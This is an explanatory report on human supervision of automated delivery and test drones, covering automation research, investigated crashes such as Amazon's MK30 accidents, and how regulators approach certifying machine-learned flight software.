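A human takeover may disrupt the software after the person hands back control. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) describes a learned controller that keeps a memory of recent events. In simulation, a person briefly took over once per flight to avoid a collision or steer the drone toward its destination. The "lost-success rate", which measures how often interruptions made the controller fail when it would otherwise have succeeded, was about 0.65. Versions designed to cope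 with interruptions reduced it to between 0.21 and 0.25, in tests of forty flights each. A sensible correction can therefore lead to a failure a little later, and someone reading the flight log might blame the pilot.

Manual skill fades over weeks or months, so experiments lasting a few hours can't measure the loss. For a pilot who flies inspections, the skills at risk are fairly obvious, such as holding a drone steady in wind without satellite positioning. A delivery pilot may never fly by hand, and the FAA's proposed Part 108 would bar joystick control in routine flight beyond visual line of sight. That pilot has little hand-flying skill to lose but still needs to diagnose unfamiliar faults and choose between sending the drone home and landing it at once. If such choices come up only twice a year, the pilot's ability to make them can also fade from lack of practice, which is the problem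 Bainbridge described.

### The price of more automation

This suggests that more automation should improve ordinary performance but make rare failures harder to handle. Onnasch and colleagues tested that idea in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments from aviation, process control and other fields. They ranked the systems in each experiment from least to most automated and used Kendall's tau to measure how closely that ranking matched the ranking of people's results. Tau runs from −1, which means that results went down with every step in automation, to +1, which means that they went up with every step.

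As automation increased, routine performance tended to improve (average +0.51), but performance after the automation broke down and people had to do the job themselves tended to get worse (average −0.34). Workload (−0.24) and situation awareness (−0.29) also tended to fall, though individual experiments disagreed.

The trade-off looked sharper when automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. A drone system that analyses information might mark an approaching aircraft on the screen, while one that chooses the action would decide which way to turn. Six experiments compared these two kinds of automation, and their averages were +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown. The second figure appears to rest on only two experiments, because the other four don't seem to have measured performance after a breakdown. The proposed explanation is that people who choose the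 actions themselves stay more aware of what is going on.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such findings can predict performance in real, complex workplaces, where behaviour emerges from many interacting parts. Their objection is partly justified, because most of the pooled experiments tested students. The direction of the effect is probably the same for drones, but its size could be quite different.

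### What "human error" covers

Accident records seem to confirm the laboratory results. Kelley and colleagues cite a 2014 investigation in which Whitlock examined more than 400 mishaps with US military drones since 2001 and named inattention as one of the main causes. The investigation covers military flying up to 2014, so its findings may not apply to a modern delivery fleet.

The word "inattention" also leaves much unexplained, since the same investigation pointed to how little the pilots could sense. A pilot on board feels an engine start to shake, while a remote pilot feels nothing and has to find the problem on a screen. From the same facts, an investigator could write that the pilot failed to notice the vibration, which would be counted as human error, or that the control station gave no clear sign of it, which would be counted as a design problem.

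The recorded cause of a crash affects what the operator does to prevent the next one. Suppose ten drones crash after their pilots miss a change of mode. If the crashes are recorded as pilot error, the operator will probably order more training. But if all ten pilots were using a display that showed the mode in small grey letters, larger letters might prevent more crashes for less money. The operator could check by testing other competent pilots on both displays. Zhang argues in *Effect of Interface Design on Cognitive Workload in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* that drone researchers have concentrated on adding automation and have often overlooked usable displays.

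### Remedies and their measured effects

Mkrtchyan and colleagues tried to teach bored supervisors to look away from the screen and back at intervals, as the second-best performer in the earlier study had done. Nine students supervised simulated vehicles in two four-hour sessions, one of them with chimes that reminded them to look at the screen. Scores were slightly lower with the chimes, but not significantly. Some students were already watching and couldn't see why the chimes kept sounding. The group was unusually attentive, ignoring the screen only 12 percent of the time, so the chimes had little to correct. They did seem to help one student, the most distracted of the nine.

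Alerts should be less of a nuisance if they appear only when someone has missed something. In *Eyes on the Mission*, Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026) used an eye tracker to trigger such alerts. Twenty-five students, most with military training, protected a simulated convoy using three drones. If a student didn't look at an important change, such as the loss of a drone, within three seconds, a message or flashing box appeared. Each student did one session with these alerts and one without.

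Scores were higher with the aid overall, but the improvement appeared only among students who used it in their second session. One simple possibility is that the aid and a session's practice each help by about the same amount, so the two gains add up for students who get the aid second and cancel out for those who get it first. The aid may also help only people who already know the task. How it worked is unclear, because students did not make their first decision after an interruption significantly faster with it, and 88 percent said they hadn't noticed the alerts.

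Wang and colleagues got a larger effect by using touch. Their participants wore a vest that vibrated when another drone approached. The position of the pulse on the wearer's back gave the drone's horizontal direction, even when that drone was ahead. A second pulse meant that the drone was above if it was on the upper chest, or below if it was on the abdomen. Awareness ratings for the drone rose from 16.0 with screens alone to 21.5 with the vest added, about the level for the car on screens alone. Workload did not change significantly. The simulation triggered the vest correctly every time, but a real detector would miss some aircraft and react to some birds.

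Limits on workload, such as a maximum number of drones per pilot, protect pilots from overload but not from boredom. Performance in the soldiers' experiment declined at both the low and the high event rate. Neither a second task nor a bright-light visor clearly helped, though the pandemic had reduced the sample size. Shorter turns at the screen seem sensible because the decline begins after 15 minutes, but the experiment didn't test them, and every change of pilot is another chance to lose track of the drones.

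Adaptive automation changes how much the software does depending on the person's state, so it must first recognise that state. Ficarella and colleagues found that people visually explored the display less both after long waits and late in the session, but that blinks, eyelid opening and other measures could distinguish the two conditions. This distinction would be useful because a disengaged pilot may need something to do, while a tired one needs rest. Eye measurements also predicted slow responses better than chance, but they are far from reliable enough for deciding who should control a drone.

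### The case for removing the person

If people supervise drones badly and the remedies help only modestly, it may be safer to remove the supervisor, which would eliminate the risks of boredom and mistaken takeovers. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence for this view. In the study, 274 people watched videos from a simulated delivery drone that ran into trouble ten times, and they had up to seven seconds each time to choose an action. An aid that was always right in the first nine cases left six, four, two or only one of the actions available.

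Cutting the number of options from six to four or two did not significantly change accuracy, perhaps because the aid first removed the worst options, which people would have avoided anyway. Accuracy rose only when one option remained, when the person contributed almost nothing. People with one option also felt less responsible for a crash. Faas and colleagues ask whether the law should require human oversight in such cases, since the person could become a scapegoat.

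The aid in the experiment was always right, which largely decided the result in advance, because people aren't needed to choose an action that software always gets right. The experiment therefore couldn't measure how often people would rescue a drone when the software was wrong, which is the main argument for keeping them. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) makes a broader objection, calling the variability of human behaviour an indispensable asset without which few of engineers' usual safety measures would work. Engineers tend to treat it as a liability. Even without a pilot, the people who design the software, maintain the drones and plan the routes can still make errors.

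The disagreement comes down to a quantity that operators could measure:

crashes prevented = software failures × share the pilot rescues − needless interventions × share that end in a crash

In an invented example of 10,000 flights, the software fails on 10, and the pilot rescues 60 percent of those. The pilot also intervenes needlessly 50 times, and 4 percent of those interventions cause a crash. On balance, the pilot prevents 10 × 0.6 − 50 × 0.04 = 4 crashes. If better software fails on only 2 flights and a less practised pilot rescues half of them, the result is 2 × 0.5 − 50 × 0.04 = −1, so the pilot causes one more crash than they prevent. People who think pilot supervision makes automated flight safer and people who think it makes it more dangerous can therefore both be right, about different drones or about the same drone in different years.

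To get the real figures, operators would have to log every intervention and replay it in simulation to see what the software would have done alone. A direct trial would compare similar flights with and without a pilot able to intervene. If there were 6 crashes per 10,000 flights in one group and 10 in the other, as in the first example, the trial would need roughly 80,000 flights in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. It would also need to include bad weather, failed sensors and obstacles that the software's designers had not planned for, because a trial confined to easy conditions would favour removing the pilot.

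## Accidents involving automated drones

Laboratory studies of supervision leave out most of the faults that cause real drones to crash. Investigators' reports describe those faults, and some reports also show how long a person had to respond. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil aviation accidents separately from the FAA and determines their probable causes. Its records include several crashes of Amazon's MK30 delivery drone. The MK30 weighs about 83 pounds, takes off on six propellers and then flies on its wings at up to 73 miles an hour.

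### False altitude readings in Oregon

On 16 December 2024, Amazon was testing a software upgrade at its range in Pendleton, Oregon, when an MK30 drone cut power to all six propellers at 217 feet and fell to the ground. Four minutes later, a second MK30 did the same at 183 feet. According to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), the drones' lidar, which measures distance with laser light, gave false readings that caused the software to register a landing. The software then stopped the propellers, as it was designed to do after a landing. Amazon's previous model had a backup sensor that might have contradicted the lidar.

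RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* quotes the NTSB's probable cause as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update". The reason for the lidar's error is less certain. Claims Journal reports that the update had made the lidar more susceptible to rain, but FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* notes that the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day.

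Nobody could have saved either drone once its propellers stopped, because a fall from 217 feet takes about four seconds. The test team's best chance to save the second drone was to end or postpone its flight during the four minutes between the crashes.

Amazon paused its drone deliveries in January 2025 to update the software. It attributed the pause to dust, which it had found could disturb the altitude sensors in the Arizona desert, and said the crashes were not the main reason. In a statement carried by Drone News Africa, it added, "We expect incidents like these to occur in those tests." Deliveries resumed in April.

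NTSB's *Amazon MK30, N265PA, accident occurred on February 21, 2025* (2025) describes a test Amazon ran during the pause to see how an MK30 would abandon a delivery and land. Staff put a cart in the delivery area, and an employee flew another drone over the MK30. The MK30 detected the other drone and descended, but hit the cart. It came to rest on the ground, then made an unplanned climb, began to oscillate and crashed.

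The NTSB attributed the accident to the drone's failure to keep clear of an obstacle, but its coded findings list "Aircraft control - Pilot" under personnel issues. Anyone counting accidents by those codes would record this one as human error, although the narrative describes no mistake by a pilot.

### Two drones and one crane

Amazon's ground crews in Tolleson, Arizona, scanned the surrounding rooftops twice a day for new obstructions. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes the board's records, gives the sequence for 1 October 2025:

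- At 6:58 a.m. the crews scanned the area and found nothing in the way.
- Between 7:30 and 8:00 a construction crew raised a mobile crane about 1.25 miles from Amazon's delivery centre.
- At 9:47 an MK30 left the centre on a route planned at about 200 feet.
- At 9:49 it hit the crane's boom.
- At about 9:58 a second MK30 hit the same crane, which had stopped work.

The next scan would have been around midday. The weather was calm and clear, with ten miles of visibility, yet the first drone held its course and height until its data stopped about 150 feet from the crane. The software may have missed the boom or recognised it too late, but the NTSB's factual report doesn't establish which and gives no probable cause. The second drone descended from about 200 feet to 60 before contact ended, but FLYING notes that it may already have hit the crane by then.

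A person had a much better chance of preventing the second collision than the first. The first drone took about a minute and forty seconds to reach the crane. If the second flew the same route, it took off at about 9:56, seven minutes after the first collision. Someone who noticed that the first drone had stopped transmitting could have kept the second on the ground.

Particle.news' *Amazon Restarts Tolleson Drone Deliveries After Two MK30s Hit Crane* reports that Amazon said an internal review had found no fault in its systems. Amazon added visual inspections for moving obstructions and resumed deliveries within days. The pilots' association AOPA argued that two crashes into one obstacle "would seem to indicate that a systemic problem exists". Both could be right, because if Amazon relied on its ground crews to find cranes, every component may have worked as intended while the drones' safety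 depended on two inspections a day.

### Cables and walls near customers' homes

On 18 November 2025, an Amazon MK30 drone clipped an internet cable in Waco, Texas, as it climbed away after a delivery. It then made what Amazon calls a "safe contingent landing", in which the drone searches for a clear spot and comes down.

A similar strike a year later ended worse. On 20 November 2026, an MK30 delivered shampoo to a house in Huntington Woods, Michigan. On its way up, it hit a fibre-optic cable and a neighbour's garage, then became tangled in power lines, according to the FAA notice described in *Amazon's Seven-Minute Shampoo Drone Delivery Ends in a Federal Investigation* (Gil, 2026). The customer said the cable knocked off a propeller.

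The FAA is investigating the incident. Amazon said that nobody was hurt, that such incidents are "extremely rare" and that it investigates whenever a delivery goes wrong. No public account explains what the drone's sensors detected. A pilot could have helped by spotting the cable before the drone began to climb, but would have had only moments to act once the climb started. The only fix reported so far is that the customer's home is now on a no-drone list.

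In February 2026 another MK30 hit an apartment building in Richardson, Texas. AVweb's *Amazon Drone Crashes Into Texas Apartment Building* (2026) reports minimal damage and investigations by Amazon and the FAA, but gives no cause.

### A disarm switch in Warwickshire

The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) traced another crash to a software change. Its report *PW Orca* (2025) describes a 39-kilogram drone that was flying automatically between a farm and a field beside a hospital in Coventry on 25 March 2025. The remote pilot commanded it from a computer some miles away, while a safety pilot stood at the hospital with a short-range controller. Each pilot could arm or disarm the motors, and they kept their settings matched by talking over the radio.

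When the drone left the farm for its sixth flight, the safety pilot's switch was probably still set to disarm from the previous landing. To guard against this mistake, the manufacturer had designed the drone to ignore a disarm signal until it detected the switch moving to arm and back to disarm. In November 2024, however, the manufacturer had added a 200-millisecond filter to remove glitches from the signal and had not retested this situation.

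Fifty-two seconds after takeoff, the drone came within range of the safety pilot's controller, received the disarm signal and shut off its motors at a height of 60 metres. Disarming also disabled the emergency parachute, which would otherwise have opened automatically during the fall. The drone came down in woodland open to the public. It hit nobody, but the AAIB judged that it could have killed someone.

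The safety pilot could have prevented the crash by moving one switch at any time before the drone came into range. The checklist did not require the two pilots to confirm that their settings matched. The operator had not realised that the emergency button would not open the parachute after the motors stopped.

The manufacturer corrected the software, warned other operators and rewrote its manuals. It also considered removing the ability to disarm the drone in flight. The operator grounded all drones of that type and added the missing check. The manufacturer argued that the safety pilot was an unnecessary complication because none of its other customers used one. Adding a safety pilot did introduce a new way for the drone to crash, but the mistake would have been harmless if the software had worked as the manual described.

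### Failed navigation and changes of mode

In December 2025 a fixed-wing drone on a test flight over Salisbury Plain, in southern England, flew out of its geofence, the boundary set in its software. AAIB's *Experimental Drone Variant 4J* (2026) explains that one module handled visual navigation and also decided when to switch to another source, such as satellite positioning. When the module failed, it could not make the switch. The crew tried to restore navigation, checked that the drone was not over a populated area and deliberately brought it down.

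The operator never established whether the fault was in hardware or software. The operator put switching logic in the flight control system, so that a failed module would no longer have to detect its own failure, and added a clear warning to alert the pilot to bad position data.

The crew's intervention worked on Salisbury Plain, but in an earlier British accident, in June 2023, the pilot's response made matters worse. A Malloy T150 flying in manual mode crossed its geofence and switched itself to an automatic mode. The pilot reduced the throttle and switched back to manual mode, but the throttle was now too low for manual flight, and the drone crashed. According to the AAIB, the operator has stopped using the manual mode.

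On 1 March 2026, a military Skyranger drone in Harstad, Norway, accelerated, stopped responding to its pilot and hit a building. The Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority's *Report on military aviation incident involving a Skyranger drone* (2026) attributes the crash to a combination of environmental effects that earlier testing had not revealed. The authority wants buyers to test drones in realistic conditions before acquiring them, rather than rely only on declarations that the drones meet requirements.

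That May, a pilot surveying power lines in London relied on a DJI drone's obstacle avoidance, and the drone hit one of the lines. The AAIB (2026) notes that the system was not designed to detect power lines.

### Two delivery accidents in Ireland

In July 2022, a bolt on one of Manna's delivery drones broke from metal fatigue. The *Final Report* (2024) of Ireland's Air Accident Investigation Unit describes how a propeller blade came off and hit a person on the ground. The loss of the blade caused vibration that destroyed a motor, and the drone then opened its parachute. The parachute worked, but it could not protect people from the loose blade. The Irish Times' *Man injured by fallen drone propeller while mowing lawn, investigators say* (2024) reports that the man had a small cut and that Manna later redesigned the propeller hub.

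In June 2023 a Manna drone hit a building while descending to make a delivery, then opened its parachute. In Dublin Inquirer's *Amid plans for food delivery drones to spread across Dublin*, Manna says the remote pilot was looking at a flat image without the lidar's height data. The pilot needed that data before approving the descent. The AAIU published its *Final Report* (2026) almost three years after the accident.

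### Causes and the role of machine learning

Most of these accidents had more than one cause.

| Accident | Causes | Was a learned component at fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Oregon, December 2024 | Sensing; software change | Unknown |
| Oregon, February 2025 | Sensing or control | Unknown |
| Arizona, October 2025 | Missing map information; possibly sensing | Unknown |
| Waco, Richardson and Huntington Woods | Not established; cables involved in two | Unknown |
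| Warwickshire, March 2025 | Software change; human action | No |
| Salisbury Plain, December 2025 | Failure of the navigation module | Unknown |
| Malloy T150, June 2023 | Human action after an automatic mode change | No sign of it |
| Harstad, March 2026 | Environmental effects; too little testing | Unknown |
| London, May 2026 | Human action; limits of the sensors | Unknown |
| Ireland, July 2022 | Mechanical failure, closer to design than maintenance | No |
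| Ireland, June 2023 | Height data missing from the pilot's display | No sign of it |

No investigator showed that a learned component caused any of these crashes, but several of the reports contain too little information about the software to rule one out. "Failure to maintain clearance" could mean that a trained detector missed the cart, or that it detected the cart and a conventional planner chose a bad path. To find out which, investigators would need the recorded sensor data and the output of each part of the software.

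None of the accidents was clearly caused by link failure alone. The Harstad drone stopped responding, but the published cause is broader than link failure, and the Warwickshire drone crashed when a radio link came back.

News databases can give a false impression of what investigators know. The OECD's *Amazon AI Delivery Drone Crashes Into Texas Apartment Building, Causing Property Damage* (2026), a machine-written entry in an AI incident monitor, counts the Richardson crash as an AI incident because the drone makes deliveries autonomously. It also mentions a small grass fire, but AVweb reports that fire officials found none.

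### Why accident rates are hard to compare

The official categories don't reflect how serious an event was. The NTSB classed the crane collisions, which started a battery fire, as incidents, but classed the collision with a cart on a test range as an accident. It called the Waco cable strike a "non-action event" and left it to the FAA. A count limited to NTSB accidents would therefore omit the crane collisions.

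Some events reach investigators late or not at all. Manna's 2022 accident injured someone, but the AAIU did not receive the required notification. The public knows about Amazon's dust problem because Amazon chose to explain its pause. In Britain, the confidential reporting scheme CHIRP collects accounts from drone pilots, including one titled "I forgot my Drone was in the Sky". CHIRP's *Drone FEEDBACK Edition 16* (2026) links several of its reports to unsuitable settings in automated flight plans. Such accounts help explain why accidents happen, but nobody knows what share of events they represent.

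Calculating an accident rate also requires a measure of how much the drones flew. Flight hours are best for comparing aircraft, but Amazon and Manna have publicised flights or deliveries instead. Manna had completed more than 300,000 deliveries by June 2026, according to Unmanned Airspace, and Dublin Inquirer found three Manna events on the AAIU's list. Gil reports that Amazon made "hundreds of thousands" of deliveries in 2026, a year in which two of its crashes became public. That total could be anywhere from 200,000 to 900,000.

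With so few accidents, chance has a large effect on the result. The last column below gives a 95 percent interval, the range of underlying rates reasonably consistent with the number of accidents observed.

| Drones | Accidents | Amount of flying | Rate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Orca that crashed | 1 | 14 flight hours | 72 per 1,000 hours | 2 to 400 |
| Manna | 3 | 300,000 deliveries | 1.0 per 100,000 deliveries | 0.2 to 2.9 |
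| Amazon in 2026, low total | 2 | 200,000 deliveries | 1.0 per 100,000 deliveries | 0.1 to 3.6 |
| Amazon in 2026, high total | 2 | 900,000 deliveries | 0.2 per 100,000 deliveries | 0.03 to 0.8 |

The Orca figure is the only one based on flight hours, and it is badly biased because the AAIB published that drone's hours only after it crashed. The manufacturer had built 26 Orcas, and this was the type's first accident. If all 26 had flown for 14 hours each, the rate would fall to about 3 accidents per 1,000 hours.

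Manna's rate may also be too low, since the AAIU's list might omit some accidents and the delivery total might include flights outside Ireland. Supervision arguably worked in one of the three events. Manna says its pilot correctly ended that flight by parachute over open ground when the drone lacked lift. The intervals for Manna and Amazon overlap too much to show which company is safer.

More flights would narrow these intervals. Amazon says its drones now make nearly 6,000 flights a day, or about two million a year. At one crash per 100,000 flights, they would crash about 20 times a year. If Amazon disclosed every crash, a year of data would give an interval of roughly 0.6 to 1.5 crashes per 100,000 flights.

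## Certifying software that learned from data

Crash investigators often cannot tell whether a learned component was at fault. Regulators have a harder task in certifying one, because they must judge how it will behave before it flies. Certification is a regulator's finding that a design meets the safety requirements. Most small drones fly without it, under limits on where and how operators may use them, but heavier drones and riskier flights can require it.

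### How engineers trace conventional software

The usual standard for software on certified aircraft is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011. Engineers first work out the worst effect a failure could have. This effect sets the software's level, which determines how much evidence they need.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | DO-178C objectives | What tests must exercise in the code |
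|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition, shown to affect its decision independently |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set amount |
| E | No safety effect | None | No set amount |

Suppose a drone must return home when its battery falls to 20 percent. Engineers turn this into a more detailed requirement, such as checking the charge once a second and selecting return mode if it is 20 percent or lower. A programmer writes a few lines of code to meet it, and testers try 21, 20 and 19 percent. The engineers record which code and tests belong to each requirement. They can then trace each requirement to its code and tests to confirm that nothing is missing, and trace the code back to confirm that all of it serves a requirement. If the tests never run a line, either a test is missing or the line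 has no purpose.

The links also show which tests to repeat after a change, so tracing should expose missed retests like the one behind the Orca crash in Warwickshire.

### Where a trained network breaks the chain

Suppose a delivery drone uses a trained network to check whether anyone is standing on the landing pad. The requirement is easy to write, but an engineer can't point to the lines of code or the network's weights that implement it.

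In conventional software, running every line of code during testing is at least some evidence that the testing was thorough, but it doesn't help with a neural network. A network runs the same multiplications and additions on every picture, so a single test case, such as a photograph of an empty lawn, can achieve 100 percent coverage. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer make this point in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. All three work for aerospace companies that would like to certify such systems.

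As the FAA explains in its AI roadmap, engineers can still use conventional methods to check that the onboard software carries out the network's arithmetic correctly. But those methods can't show that the arithmetic enables the network to recognise a person.

### EASA's alternative, step by step

EASA's approach is "learning assurance", which examines the data, the training and the finished network. EASA set out the method in a 2024 concept paper that isn't law, but certification projects can use it while the rules are being written. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists detecting obstacles on delivery pads as a possible drone application, so the landing-pad network is a realistic example.

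The developer first defines the intended function: what the system does, which decision it influences and what it should not be used for. Here the network reports whether the pad is clear, and the drone descends only if it is. The network doesn't detect overhead cables, so something else must. A safety assessment then considers what could happen if the network missed a child, and assigns a level. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept learned components only at level C or below, and it won't lower the level just because the network is a small part of a larger system.

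The developer next defines the operational design domain, which might be limited to daylight, light rain at most, and a camera height of 5 to 30 metres. Even a modest domain with four kinds of light, five of weather, six ground surfaces and three height bands contains 360 combinations, and 200 pictures of each would come to 72,000. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner (2026) argues that EASA gives developers too little guidance on deriving a network's domain from the conditions in which the whole system will operate. This is a serious gap because every later step depends on the domain being right.

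The data must cover that domain and be correctly labelled. If nearly all the snowy pictures show empty pads, the network may learn that snow means "clear". Developers also need separate sets of pictures for training, adjusting the design and the final test. If the same garden appears in the training and test sets, the network may score well by recognising the garden.

The developer trains the network on the ground and records the data, settings and software versions so that an auditor can trace how the network was made. The developer then freezes the network and converts it for the drone's smaller computer. Conversion often rounds the network's numbers to save memory, which can change an answer near the boundary between "clear" and "occupied". The developer must show that the converted network behaves as well as the original.

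The tests cover two properties. Generalisation is how well the network performs on pictures it has never seen, and EASA wants developers to put a numerical limit on its errors. One standard statistical limit, Hoeffding's inequality, is

true error rate ≤ observed error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

where n is the number of independent test pictures and δ is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong. If the network gets 1 percent of 10,000 pictures wrong and δ is 0.05, the added term is 1.2 percentage points, so the true error rate is probably below 2.2 percent. This holds only if the test pictures are a random sample of what the drone will encounter, and a developer can't easily establish that. Robustness is how well the network copes with disturbances such as blur, sensor noise or a raindrop on the lens.

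EASA also asks for two kinds of explanation. Engineers and auditors need to understand why the network gave an answer well enough to find faults. They might use a heatmap, which marks the parts of a picture that most affected the result. Remote pilots need something they can read more quickly, such as an outline around the suspected person. When nobody can fully explain the network, EASA expects extra safety measures to cover the remaining risk.

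However, Nguyen and colleagues found that explanations can make people more likely to accept the software's mistakes. A developer should therefore test whether the outline helps pilots catch errors, not only whether they find it clear.

That test is part of the human-factors work, which covers training, alerts, override and recovery. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests asking whether the person's role is realistic in normal and abnormal conditions. A pilot who supervises thirty drones and has two seconds to veto a descent does not have a realistic role.

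The last step continues for as long as the drone flies. The operator and manufacturer watch for falling performance, unexpected behaviour and changes in the incoming pictures, such as when customers start putting pads on balconies. EASA also wants systems to record data for accident investigators.

### EASA's levels and proposed rules

How much of this work a developer must do depends partly on what the AI does for its user. EASA distinguishes four levels, which are separate from the DO-178C levels and from JARUS's six levels of automation.

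| EASA level | Role of the AI | A possible drone example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers or analyses information, with no direct user interaction and no link to decisions | Sorting vibration data in the background |
| 1 | Helps a person gather information, analyse it or decide | Marking a possible missing hiker on the pilot's screen |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Choosing a new route while the pilot monitors and can intervene |
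| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Handling a blocked landing pad with nobody watching |

EASA began to turn its guidance into rules on 10 November 2025 with a proposal, NPA 2025-07. It covers levels 1 and 2 and contains general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply those standards to each field of aviation.

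The second proposal had not appeared by 10 September 2026, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). Public comments on the first had closed in March, but EASA had not yet published its responses. Until the rules are final, EASA deals with learned components through special conditions for individual projects.

On 3 June 2026, EASA published a draft of its third concept paper, which adds level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI (software that reasons from explicit facts and rules). In its announcement, EASA (2026) described operations in which the person is "either remotely present, or not present". Comments on the draft closed on 12 August. The 2024 paper concentrated on supervised learning from labelled examples, which suits a gate detector but not a network that learned to steer by trial and error. The draft matters to drone developers because reinforcement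 learning produced the steering networks of the Swift and Delft racing drones.

### How the EU AI Act reaches drones

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" AI, but only a few of its articles apply directly to such AI in drones. This is because the Act lists EU aviation law on unmanned aircraft in Section B of its Annex I, a group of product laws that keep their own approval systems.

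Article 108 of the EU AI Act amends the EU's aviation regulation. When the European Commission writes aviation rules about AI safety components, it must take into account the Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to those requirements. A drone manufacturer can therefore expect to meet them through aviation rules and deal with aviation authorities, without a second full approval under the AI Act.

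The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, extended the Commission's duty to seven more articles of the aviation regulation and moved the date for classifying AI in such products as high-risk to 2 August 2028. It also narrowed the definition of a safety component. Software that frames a cyclist in a video wouldn't count as one unless its failure could steer the drone into the cyclist.

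The same law permits, but does not require, EU countries to allow real-world tests of high-risk AI in these products before approval. The developer must first agree on a test plan with the authority. These tests could help drone developers collect the varied data that learning assurance requires.

### The FAA's approach and the joint standard

The FAA has no equivalent of EASA's proposal and works project by project. Its 2024 roadmap sets different expectations for learned AI, which is fixed after training, and learning AI, which keeps changing in use. A manufacturer can test a learned landing-pad detector, freeze it and submit that version for approval. It can then train a better version on pictures from real deliveries, but it has to show that each new version is safe, so frequent updates add work.

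A detector that uses learning AI may change after the FAA approves it, so the manufacturer would have to show that the learning process itself can never make the detector unsafe. The FAA regards this as a research problem and in 2024 expected it to remain one for more than three years. For learned AI in highly critical functions, it thought it might be able to agree on methods with other authorities in three to five years.

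An early test of the project-by-project approach was a small Collins Aerospace network that suggests efficient cruising altitudes to airline pilots. Bad advice would waste fuel, and a pilot decides whether to follow it, so the function was at level D. Collins described the network's operating domain, data, training and test results, and the FAA approved a method for showing that the network met the rules. This is a limited precedent because the network replaced a calculation engineers already understood, whereas nobody has a calculation that gives the right answer for every picture of a landing pad.

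The next cases could come from small drones, which the FAA considers ideal for gaining early experience with AI. The agency suggests that level D may be appropriate even for a system whose failure could cause loss of control, although such a system would usually be at level A on an airliner.

American and European manufacturers would prefer to do the work once. Since 2019, a joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International has been writing a common standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It would add steps for data and training to the existing process, while DO-178C would still cover the conventional software.

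Progress on a standard for certifying this software has been slow. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) reported about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026.

The first edition will cover crewed and uncrewed aircraft, but only networks trained on labelled examples, frozen before use and assigned to level C or below. It will not cover human factors or information security. A landing-pad detector could fall within this scope, but the Delft drone's steering network could not, because it was trained by reinforcement learning. The committee aims to publish an analysis by June 2027 of what reinforcement learning would require.

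EASA needs the standard in time to support its own rules, while the FAA thinks the draft puts too much emphasis on how developers build a network and too little on the finished product. The FAA wants measurements of the network itself, such as its expected error, how sharply its output changes when an input changes slightly, and whether its data cover all valid inputs. The FAA has a point, since a careful process can still produce a bad network. But these measurements also have limits, which is a reason to ask for evidence about both the process and the finished network.

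### Testing and the rule of three

The most direct evidence is a long record of flights without a failure. Suppose failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in T hours is

P(no failures) = e^(−λT)

If a fleet has a constant failure rate of λ per hour, the probability that it flies 3/λ hours without a failure is about 5 percent. A fleet that has flown T hours without a failure therefore supports, with 95 percent confidence, the conclusion that the true rate is below 3/T per hour, which statisticians call the rule of three. To show a rate below one failure per million hours, a manufacturer needs 3 / 0.000001 = 3 million failure-free hours.

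One drone flying day and night would take about 342 years to complete the required 3 million hours, while a thousand drones flying eight hours a day would take a little over a year. Amazon's 6,000 flights a day would reach that total in about eight years if each flight lasted ten minutes. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours.

Those hours count only if the software and the conditions stay the same. After an update, the manufacturer can argue that earlier flights are still relevant, but the formula alone no longer supports that argument. Three million hours over Arizona suburbs are also weak evidence of how the software will perform in Michigan in November, with different light, bare trees and cables.

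Counting pictures instead of hours doesn't solve the problem. A camera that takes 90 pictures a second produces 324,000 an hour, but consecutive pictures are nearly identical, so a network that misses a child in one will probably miss the same child in the next.

Simulation can supply millions of flight hours cheaply, and developers can fill them with dangerous situations that rarely occur in real flights. But the result depends on how accurately the simulator reproduces real flight. A manufacturer could simulate 3 million hours of flight without discovering a fault that the simulator can't produce, such as the position errors behind some of the Delft drone's crashes.

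### Proving what a network will do

A test checks one input at a time, whereas a mathematical proof can cover every input in a range. Consider a tiny network with one input, x, between 0 and 1:

h₁ = max(0, 2x − 1)
h₂ = max(0, 1 − x)
output = h₁ + h₂

Suppose a safe output must never exceed 1.5. Taken separately, h₁ and h₂ can each reach 1, so a crude upper limit on the output is 2, which is too high to prove the output safe. A verification program can find a tighter limit by splitting the range of x in half. When x is between 0 and 0.5, h₁ is 0 and h₂ is at most 1, so the output is at most 1. When x is between 0.5 and 1, h₁ is at most 1 and h₂ is at most 0.5, so the output is at most 1.5. This proves that the output stays within the safe limit for every possible x, including values that testers might not think to try.

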